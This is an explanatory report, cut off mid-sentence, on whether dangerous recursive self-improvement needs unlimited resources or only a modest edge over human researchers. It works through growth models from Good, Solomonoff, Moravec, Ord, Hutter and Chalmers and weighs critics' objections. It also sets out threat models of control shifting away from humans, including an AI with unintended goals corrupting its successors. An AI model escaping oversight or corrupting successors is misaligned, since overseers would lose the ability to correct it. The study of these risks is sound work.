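# Does dangerous AI require unlimited resources or unlimited ability?

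## What is the disagreement about?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that this loop could end with machines nobody can control. They disagree about what this would require. Some think the danger arises only with a system that has unlimited computing power, never stops improving, or can do everything. Others think a system modestly better than human AI researchers would be enough to start the loop.

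The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

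Good's definition requires superiority over every person, at every intellectual activity, by a wide margin. The inference depends on only one of those activities, the design of machines, and it isn't obvious that the margin has to be wide. Later writers dropped the other requirements. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog post that goes on to doubt the conclusion, gives the weaker premise that people will eventually build an AI "slightly better than us at AI design", which should be able to design one better than itself, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version Yampolskiy (2015) summarises in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, likewise starts from a system that can build another only slightly more capable.

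### What the words mean

Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Yampolskiy uses a much narrower definition, in which a system must escape diminishing returns altogether and its improvements must grow more substantial with time. He contrasts this with a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero. The narrow definition would also exclude a system that made itself a hundred times better and then stopped. The wider definition is more useful because the narrow one requires improvement to be unlimited.

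Researchers use "intelligence explosion" in two incompatible senses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI capabilities that "go to infinity in finite time". If AI research made ten years' progress in six months and then stopped completely, that would be an explosion only in the first sense. The research group Forethought concedes in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that any exact speed requirement is "fairly arbitrary". From here on, this report uses the first, finite sense, except where a cited author means infinity.

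A software intelligence explosion is a speed-up in AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also holds the number of human researchers fixed. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or staff. If a company's progress speeds up only because it keeps building data centres, the acceleration is not self-sustaining, because it would end when the building stopped. Cunningham and colleagues allow that self-sustaining acceleration may be temporary, with feedback that is strong enough for a while and then weakens.

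Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, written A, which doubles each time the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves. As a simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues use the time it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled about every nine months.

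Computation, or "compute", has three main uses in AI development. Training compute is used to build models, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that serve as AI researchers. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among the three, so it could run a vast number of automated researchers and have too little compute left to test their ideas.

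Research parity is the point at which AI can do AI research as well as human researchers at the same cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this "R&D automatability" and note that a company might reach it and keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. They also use it to correct Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. If ideas get harder to find fast enough, or some other input runs short, a laboratory could automate all its research and still see progress slow.

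Finally, a shift of control is a change after which people, or all but a few people, can no longer correct or overrule what AI systems do on important matters. Chan and colleagues worry about AI systems that escape human oversight, and also about a state or company that uses obedient AI to escape the checks on its own power. They argue that these checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. The words "all but a few" cover this second case. The most extreme shift is what Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to get it back, though people may remain alive and prosperous.

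### Three things "unlimited" can mean

The word can describe what a system has, how far it improves, or how many things it can do.

No physical machine will have unlimited resources, meaning inexhaustible computing power, energy and materials. Yampolskiy reviews work on the ultimate limits of computation, which follow from constraints such as the speed of light and quantum noise, and concludes that they also limit how intelligent a machine can be. He adds that present computers are far from the limits set by the supply of matter.

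Capability that grows without limit is a different matter, and resources would not guarantee it. Checkers has an optimal strategy, and once a program plays it, no amount of extra hardware can make the program play better. Growth without limit can also be slow. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy supposes that machine intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. Intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line, so it eventually passes every finite level but never explodes. The ten years' progress in six months imagined earlier is the reverse case, explosive but bounded. Reaching infinity at a finite date is a much stronger condition than growing without limit, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it in reality.

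The remaining sense of "unlimited" is competence at an endless range of tasks. Good's phrase "all the intellectual activities" suggests this sense, as do ideal agents such as AIXI, a mathematical construction that assumes infinite computing power. Real systems can excel at one task without being able to do others. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself to play the board game Go better than any human, on finite hardware, and learned no other skill. Breadth may matter less to control than it seems. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that more limited systems can already be hard to control when people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to important decisions.

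### Two arguments

The threshold argument holds that a finite edge over people is enough. In premises it runs:

1. AI systems will become at least slightly better than human researchers at designing AI, at a cost that lets a developer run many of them.
2. Those systems will speed up the making of their successors so much that, within a limited time, the leading system or its owner is far ahead of everyone else.
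3. A lead of some finite size, within reach of this process, is enough to shift control.
4. So control could shift without unlimited resources, endless growth or mastery of every task.

Someone could accept the first premise and reject the second, arguing that the research gets harder as fast as the researchers improve. Someone else could accept both and deny the third, because armies, courts and rival companies do not give way to whoever has the cleverest software. The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the question similarly. It describes a singularity hypothesis as the claim that growth in a particular quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will bring a break in human history. The last claim needs its own support. Good's argument is of this kind, with a very high threshold and a mostly unstated third premise.

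The limit argument reasons backwards from an ideal:

1. A perfectly rational agent, or a system at the end of unlimited self-improvement, would be beyond human control.
2. Real AI systems that improve themselves will approach that ideal.
3. So real AI systems that improve themselves will pass beyond human control.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because something true at the limit may not be true at any point before it. A regular polygon gets closer to a circle as it gains sides, for example, but it always has corners. A defender can fix the argument by naming a level of ability, short of the ideal, at which people would lose control. But that level is finite, so the defender is then making the threshold argument. Studying ideal agents may still help show which way improvement tends to push a system, but not how much improvement is dangerous.

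### Where the critics' objection lands

Several critics treat the limit argument as the only one. Nassim Arifette and Darius Dabert, two master's students who wrote *Why Recursive Self-Improvement Might Not Be the Existential Risk We Fear* for a course hackathon, list "infinite feedback loops" and "unlimited resources" among the key assumptions behind the idea. They respond that chips, energy supplies and thermodynamics all impose limits. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, another sceptical post, argues against a "near-infinite amount of improvement in weeks, if not faster". It puts the chance of this far below 0.01%, on the grounds that every research field in history has run into diminishing returns. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) looks for "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement" and finds no instance up to November 2025, only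 modest gains over a cycle or two followed by a plateau.

These are good objections to the limit argument, because a finite universe contains no infinite loops and any case for danger that needs one fails. But a ceiling blocks the second premise of the threshold argument only if it is just a little above human ability at AI research. The laws of thermodynamics do set a minimum energy for computation, but none of the three critics shows that the ceiling is that low. El Louadi's demand for open-endedness also goes beyond the text he is criticising. He says Good predicted intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects", but Good's definition compares the machine with the cleverest person and does not require it to keep improving forever.

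The critics' argument about diminishing returns applies even if the other side assumes nothing infinite. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that turns out to be 3% more efficient. The firm saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than sixteen years to recover its investment. The feedback is real but far too weak to sustain itself. If AI research has similar returns, a system slightly better than people at AI design will build a successor that is slightly better again, after which the gains will shrink. The Princeton post's T log T curve raises the same doubt in another form. Both objections challenge the second premise of the threshold argument.

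How much diminishing returns slow AI progress depends on whether AI resembles the fields it is being compared with. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* argues that it does. Science produces tools, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, that speed up further research, and successful firms reinvest their profits, yet neither process has led to runaway growth. Chan and colleagues reply that AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. A microscope leaves the biologist's job in place, while AI systems replace researchers on a growing share of tasks, so each software advance speeds up more of the research process. The post also dismissed self-directed AI research as nowhere in sight, which is now out of date. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of the company's research and development work with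 only high-level human supervision.

Interviews with researchers suggest that most of the disagreement is about this second premise. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the transcripts included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as shortages of compute or data. The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously, since the interviewers recruited partly from authors who had written on it, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.

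The disagreement is largely about degree. One question is whether AI-assisted research makes AI progress accelerate, and by how much. Another is whether the acceleration would sustain itself without more chips or staff, or fade as problems got harder, experiments waited for hardware and training runs took months. A third is how large a lead, and in which skills, would leave others unable to correct an AI system or its owner. These questions need separate answers. Progress could double in speed and still depend entirely on new data centres. Acceleration could sustain itself for years while rivals stayed close enough behind to restrain the leader. A burst that ended within months could already have put one company or AI system too far ahead for anyone else to correct.

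## Does dangerous self-improvement have to be growth without limit?

The infinities in arguments about self-improving AI mostly come from one short equation. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that more efficient AI does research faster, which raises A further. Economists usually write the loop as

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p, the growth exponent, measures how strongly the rate depends on A's current level. If p is 0, A grows in a straight line. If p is ½, A grows roughly with the square of time. If p is 1, growth is exponential, so A doubles at regular intervals. If p is more than 1, A passes every finite number before some fixed date. Ord calls any growth that does this "singular growth". The value of p depends on how much research effort each gain in A adds and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

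The dividing line is exactly 1 because doublings of A get shorter only when p is above 1. When p is 2, doubling A quadruples the rate at which A rises, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many doublings take two years in total. When p is 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, and the total is about 15 years if the first again takes a year. When p is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so infinitely many of them cannot fit into a finite time.

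The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation exactly for any exponent p above 1. In his units, A becomes infinite at time 10 if p is 1.1 and at time 100 if p is 1.01. This happens later as p gets closer to 1, but it happens for every p above 1. Early on, growth with p at 1.1 is similar to growth with p at 1. By time 1, A has grown 2.87-fold in the first case and 2.72-fold in the second. By time 5, it has grown 1,024-fold and 148-fold, which is a large difference, though both values are still finite.

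### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of learning from data, worked out an early version of the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person in several fields, including computer science. People would keep buying copies, which would join human computer scientists in making computers cheaper.

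In his model, the research community, people and machines together, grows at a rate equal to annual spending times the computing power that a dollar buys. That computing power grows by a percentage proportional to the size of the community. The human community alone had been doubling computing power per dollar every four years, so a community twice as large would double it every two. As computers get cheaper, the same spending adds more machine researchers, which make computers cheaper still.

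At any positive level of spending, the community in this model becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if the yearly budget could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community. It would take 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

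Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities like this one usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past progress had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure of the next one. "Though infinity is a bit high," he wrote, growth by a factor of at least 100 in about 11 years seemed very likely. He based his worries about society on that factor of 100. He listed what the previous century had produced, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked what would happen if people had to absorb all of it in one year.

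Later writers reduced the p = 2 case of the model to a series that is easier to remember. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems are the researchers, the first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

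Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think, because somebody has to build and test each new machine. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting level, both in this case and with people alone, who would double it every two years.

| Years elapsed | People alone | AI, no minimum | AI, three-month minimum |
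|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

The minimum doubling time prevents speed from becoming infinite, so it grows exponentially instead. But speed still rises sixteenfold every year, compared with a factor of 1.4 for people alone. A minimum makes very little difference by itself, but its length matters a great deal. If no doubling could take less than a year, speed in year 6 would be 32 times its starting level, which is four times what people alone would reach but hardly an explosion.

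Both the original model and the short series assume that research effort turns into faster computers at a constant rate. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried weaker assumptions. He first supposed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing power, but called this "surely too optimistic" because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. Growth still became infinite even when computing power rose only with the square of knowledge. It became exponential when computing power rose in simple proportion to knowledge.

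### Faster than exponential, without an infinity

In the equation with kAᵖ, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. Suppose instead that A rises at a rate f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, a small further gain takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the date of infinity:

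t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if the integral is finite; otherwise A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite at time 1. With f(A) = A log A and a starting level above 1, the integral is infinite, so A is finite at every date. It still grows faster than any exponential, because its percentage growth rate keeps rising.

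A finite value can still be enormous. If A starts at 2 and grows at a rate of A log A, it is about 170 at time 2, about 1.1 million at time 3 and more than 10¹⁶ at time 4. Ord suggests this rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. He doesn't put much weight on this, since a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would break the pattern. Moravec had noticed the same boundary, and found that squaring the logarithm made A reach infinity in a finite time.

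The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word "singularity", also preferred the A log A form. According to Ord, Kurzweil liked it because it avoids the infinity, and he found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil, three of the writers most closely associated with runaway growth, all worked with these equations, and at least two of them did not think the infinity would be real. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "singularity" and remarks that few people, if any, find "infinite progress" plausible. He complains that the word has led critics to assume that a technological singularity must be a mathematical one, which they can then dismiss as unphysical.

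The opposite mistake is to reject a model because it contains an infinity. Sandberg discusses an economic analysis that does this. It rules out every p above 1 because knowledge would become infinite in finite time, which it takes to be impossible. It also rules out every p below 1, because knowledge would then have had to start from nothing at a definite date in the past, and it concludes that knowledge can only grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that a model doesn't need to hold for all time. Growth with p above 1 might describe the next decade well and then stop applying, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until the food runs out.

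### Generations take time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in A immediately sped up the search for the next one. Real systems improve in steps. Someone trains a model, the model helps with research, and eventually a better model replaces it. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. Those steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI development can take months or years.

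Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, A cannot become infinite at a finite date, because only finitely many generations fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount, however large. For example, if each generation adds A² to A, which would produce an infinity in the continuous model, the result is A log A growth, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

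For an infinity, generation times have to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added up over infinitely many generations, have a finite total.
2. The gains in A, added up over the same generations, have no finite total.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the times shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so infinity is not reached by any finite date. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is slightly less, the sum is finite, and infinity could be reached by a finite date.

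Ord uses these two schedules to show how sharp the boundary is. Putting numbers into his example also shows that the boundary has little to do with danger. On the 1/n schedule, let each generation multiply A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with more than 600 digits, all in a little over two years. By Ord's theorem, this growth is not singular. On the slightly faster schedule, let the nth generation add just 1/n to A. This growth is singular and reaches infinity in about a century. But A goes up by only about 2 in the first two years, and by about 14 after 13 years and a million generations, so this process would be much safer to live with than the first, even though it goes to infinity.

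Unlike the theorem, Ord's further claim that real generation times have a minimum well above zero is a judgement about engineering, though a fairly safe one. The shortest loops can take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. But that changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless something else improves too. Redesigning a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. When loops of such different lengths run at once, it is not obvious which one counts as "the" generation, and Ord allows that some loops will have no clear generations.

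Ord describes a trajectory he finds plausible, which begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and levels off. The example with the three-month minimum follows the same path except for this last step. Its growth rate climbs for nearly four years and then stays constant.

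Whether growth is singular depends on how f behaves as A increases without limit, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after looks as if it will become infinite within a finite time, but it never does if the same pattern continues. The question of control is easier in this respect, because it depends on how far A will climb in the next few years, and that depends only on how f behaves over the range A crosses in that time.

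### Speed without runaway growth

In Ord's last case, the shape of the curve doesn't change. AI makes research ten times faster, but the speed-up never grows. Each year would then bring as much progress as humans used to make in a decade. Ord thinks that this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

He gives several reasons. AI capabilities might speed up more than safeguards such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. If each new model is a bigger jump from the last, people have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive. If progress were ten times faster, a rival three months behind would lag by 30 months of progress at the old pace. If one AI system had goals its makers did not intend, it could corrupt its successors.

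There would be much less to worry about if safety research, regulators and rival companies all became ten times faster too. Hutter imagines a simulated society in which computers speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings by the same factor. The inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. People outside could record events and study them in slow motion for a while, but they would fall further and further behind until they could not follow at all. AI might speed up some kinds of safety research as much as any other research, but it is hard to see how a court case or an election could become ten times faster.

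Machines can surpass people even if they improve at a constant pace. Sandberg describes a model, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below the human level. People are bad at telling one very weak system from another, so they see little progress for a long time. Then machine intelligence passes through the fairly narrow range of human ability and keeps rising. The model involves no feedback, and it doesn't show that control would shift to machines at that point. But it does mean that even strong evidence against acceleration is not evidence that machines will stay below the human level.

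### Where progress might stop

If growth can't go on forever, the question is how high it gets before it slows down. The simplest model with a ceiling is the logistic curve, in which A grows exponentially while it is small and levels off as it nears a maximum. Ord lists things that could set this maximum, and they would put it at very different levels.

The highest limit on self-improvement is the limit of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world, would lose games in which the other side starts with a big enough advantage, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The next limit is resources. The solar system has one star out of roughly 200 billion in the galaxy, and Sandberg notes that the volume of space anyone can reach grows only with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. Current technology has lower limits.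 The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data is another limit, because AI systems may never get enough information about skills that people do not write down. Progress might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started it.

Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the highest of these levels, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. This reasoning is the limit argument again. An explosion that stopped at the limits of neural networks might produce systems with large and predictable gaps.

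Hutter looked most closely at whether intelligence itself has a limit. He and a colleague had proposed scoring an agent's intelligence from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves its goals on average across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The ideal agent AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence has an upper bound on this measure. Hutter says this seems at first sight to rule out an intelligence explosion.

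He then shows why it may not, using chess, which like checkers has an optimal strategy. If perfect play is 1 and a program's level, I, climbs steadily towards it, nothing explodes on this scale. But someone could also measure the same program by 1/(1−I), which goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program at 0.999 is barely worse than a perfect one, but he adds that a tiny difference might sometimes decide who survives or who holds power, as a split second decides a race. He calls this "an admittedly weak analogy", and it is weak, because chess and races are set up to produce a winner and most of life is not. Still, the point about measurement is sound, because we can infer little about how much an advantage is worth in a contest from whether the scale has an upper bound.

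Hutter is more sceptical about software alone. He thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible in a simulated society with a fixed amount of computing power, "even with algorithmic improvements", but he gives little argument for this. A fixed stock of chips does limit what software can do, but we would need an estimate to know whether that limit is just above the human level or a million times higher.

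Hutter admits that he can't rule out that people are already near the top of the intelligence scale. Behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given the person's goals, so people might be better at achieving their goals than they seem. But he doubts that they are near the top, and says there are no good arguments that they are, even for biological creatures. He also argues that turning the planet into the best possible computer would transform the world, even though the result would be finite.

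A machine's speed could make it dangerous even if there is a limit to how well it can reason. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had suggested that there might be a fundamental upper bound on intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counters with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would make it very hard to control. At that speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. No such machine exists, and a million is the top of Bostrom's range, but even a system that reasoned no better than a good scientist would be far more capable than any scientist if it worked a hundred times faster.

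The lower limits on Ord's list have the best evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Nearly all of them study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. This works better when the standard is more reliable. Without a reliable standard, models that try to correct their own reasoning often fail to improve and sometimes get worse, and models trained on their own output can degrade. The survey also found limits on more open-ended self-improvement wherever current evidence allows it to be measured.

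This is good evidence that many existing loops level off, but it doesn't show how high they could go if AI took over all the research at a leading company. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders know only what the companies choose to publish about their most advanced work. A bounded loop can also improve a great deal before it reaches its limit. For example, a program that improves against a perfect proof checker has a very distant limit, which is proving every provable theorem it is given.

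### How much room is left for better software?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much progress better software alone could bring once AI has fully automated AI research. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A "year of AI progress" here means a year at the recent pace, from better chips and better software together. They forecast a large but finite burst, which depends on three quantities: how much full automation initially speeds up research, whether progress then accelerates or slows down, and how far software is from its limits.

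The last of these is the shakiest. To estimate it, they started from the efficiency of the human brain, asked various people how software might improve beyond that level and how large they guessed the gains would be, and had others review the answers. The brain is a sensible reference point because it shows that matter can learn that efficiently. But neural networks on silicon chips may not be able to, in which case the ceiling is lower. The ceiling could also be higher, since nobody has shown that the brain is anywhere near the best possible design. When a reader criticised the estimate, one of the pair agreed that the uncertainty was far wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

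As a rough calculation, suppose that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and that algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every nine months, as it did in the GPT-2 training example. For software alone to deliver three years of total progress, it would have to make six years of its usual gains, which is eight doublings, or a factor of about 250. Ten years of total progress would take about 27 doublings, or a factor of roughly 100 million. A ceiling a thousand times above the starting point would therefore allow three years of progress but not ten. Since the estimate of the ceiling comes from informed guesses, the 20% figure is much less reliable than the 60% one.

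A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a large burst, either, since diminishing returns could slow progress to a crawl long before software got near it.

### What a ceiling would have to do

Everyone in this debate can agree that self-improvement has a limit. But the limit protects people only if it is below the level at which control could shift from them to AI.

The three-month example shows that the danger depends little on whether growth runs to infinity. Suppose, for illustration, that control could shift once AI researchers were about 100 times as fast as they were at the start, the same factor that worried Solomonoff. In the version that runs to infinity, speed passes 100 just before the end of year 4. In the version with a three-month minimum, it passes 100 by the middle of year 5, so removing the infinity delays the possible shift by about six months. With people alone, it would take more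 than 13 years. Adding a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting speed would change nothing before year 5, by which time control could already have shifted. A ceiling at 50 times would prevent the shift.

The figure of 100 is invented, and nobody knows how large an advantage a system would need to escape human control. That probably depends on what the system can do and what defences it faces, so there may be no single number. Whatever the number is, the physical limits on computation are too remote to offer much reassurance. The limits of neural networks or training data might be reassuring if someone could show that they are close to the human level.

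A high ceiling could still reduce the danger of a company or state using its AI to dominate everyone else. Suppose the leader is a year ahead of its nearest rival and both double their AI's speed every three months. The leader's AI is then sixteen times as fast. Once it reaches the ceiling, the rival catches up within a year, provided that both face the same ceiling and the leader hasn't already used its advantage to stop the rival. A ceiling doesn't help human overseers catch up, because human thought isn't speeding up and the gap stays as wide as it was when the machines leveled off.

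## Why would an AI slightly better than human researchers matter?

A small edge over human researchers could become a large one in two ways. A machine that designs AI slightly better than people do might build a successor that is better still, and the gains might add up over many generations. Or a company might run so many copies that its research staff, in effect, grows a thousandfold. Philosophers have concentrated on successive improvements in design, while recent work on AI companies puts more weight on the number of copies.

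### Chalmers's chain of designers

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the most careful version of the argument about better designs. Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Chalmers allowed centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each later step.

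The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, so if AI comes from a method like that, a modest improvement is enough to produce AI+. By contrast, parents can't produce a genius by getting better at reproduction, and copying a human brain more exactly wouldn't make the copy smarter.

The step from AI+ to AI++ works by repetition:

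1. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them.
2. Suppose that a gain of δ in intelligence always brings a gain of at least δ in the intelligence of the systems one can design.
3. AI₀ could design AI₁. AI₁ is smarter by δ, so it can design AI₂, which is smarter than AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ can design AI₃ for the same reason.
4. After enough rounds, the result is AI++.

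Chalmers calls the supposition in step 2 the proportionality thesis. He notes that the argument still works if the thesis holds for only one kind of system and only 100 generations, provided that 100 gains of δ are enough to reach AI++. For example, if AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the chain needs 49 generations. If each is 50% more intelligent, it needs 12.

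If the thesis fails, the chain can stop almost at once. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations followed, no system would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the chain. Yudkowsky calls this issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thought about designing minds improves the minds that result.

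Percentages of intelligence may not mean much, and Chalmers admits that someone could rescale almost any measure of intelligence so that the argument fails. Another version of the argument therefore replaces intelligence with some ability, such as programming, that helps in building systems with more of the same ability. For this version to work, improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as skill in science or war. That link needs its own evidence, because a machine could keep getting better at programming without getting any better at war.

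Chalmers concluded only that there will be AI++ "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others: a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors was against their own interests. When Chalmers raised a possible government ban at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff thought the United States would not try one, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

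The defeaters make Chalmers's conclusion weaker than it looks. It could still be true even if a shortage of chips stopped the chain after two generations and so prevented an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is Alan Turing. Chalmers suggests that Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was relatively small, yet made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and can't show that returns would persist over dozens of generations. Thorstad also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, and points out that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a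 computer. And it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves.

Chalmers can avoid confusing intelligence with design ability by using the version of the argument that mentions only design ability. The objection about a single early observation is harder to answer. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers said that the argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and admitted having no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible.

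The same reply includes a parody inspired by a schoolteacher's remark. It defines a superteacher as someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. One reason is that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, whereas an AI designer can change the learner itself by enlarging the network or rewriting its learning rule. This difference is real, but it removes only one reason to expect diminishing returns.

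### Bostrom's crossover

An AI may be able to design a successor without doing most of the work of improving itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which a system starts to do most of that work. Before then, most of the improvement comes from people and tools outside the system. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters, describes the crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

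In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement only 0.05% faster. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and arranged their meals, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff almost 10% more productive. Google would then have reached the crossover.

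Bostrom's model of what happens next divides the effort going into improvement, which he calls optimization power, by how hard improvement is, which he calls recalcitrance:

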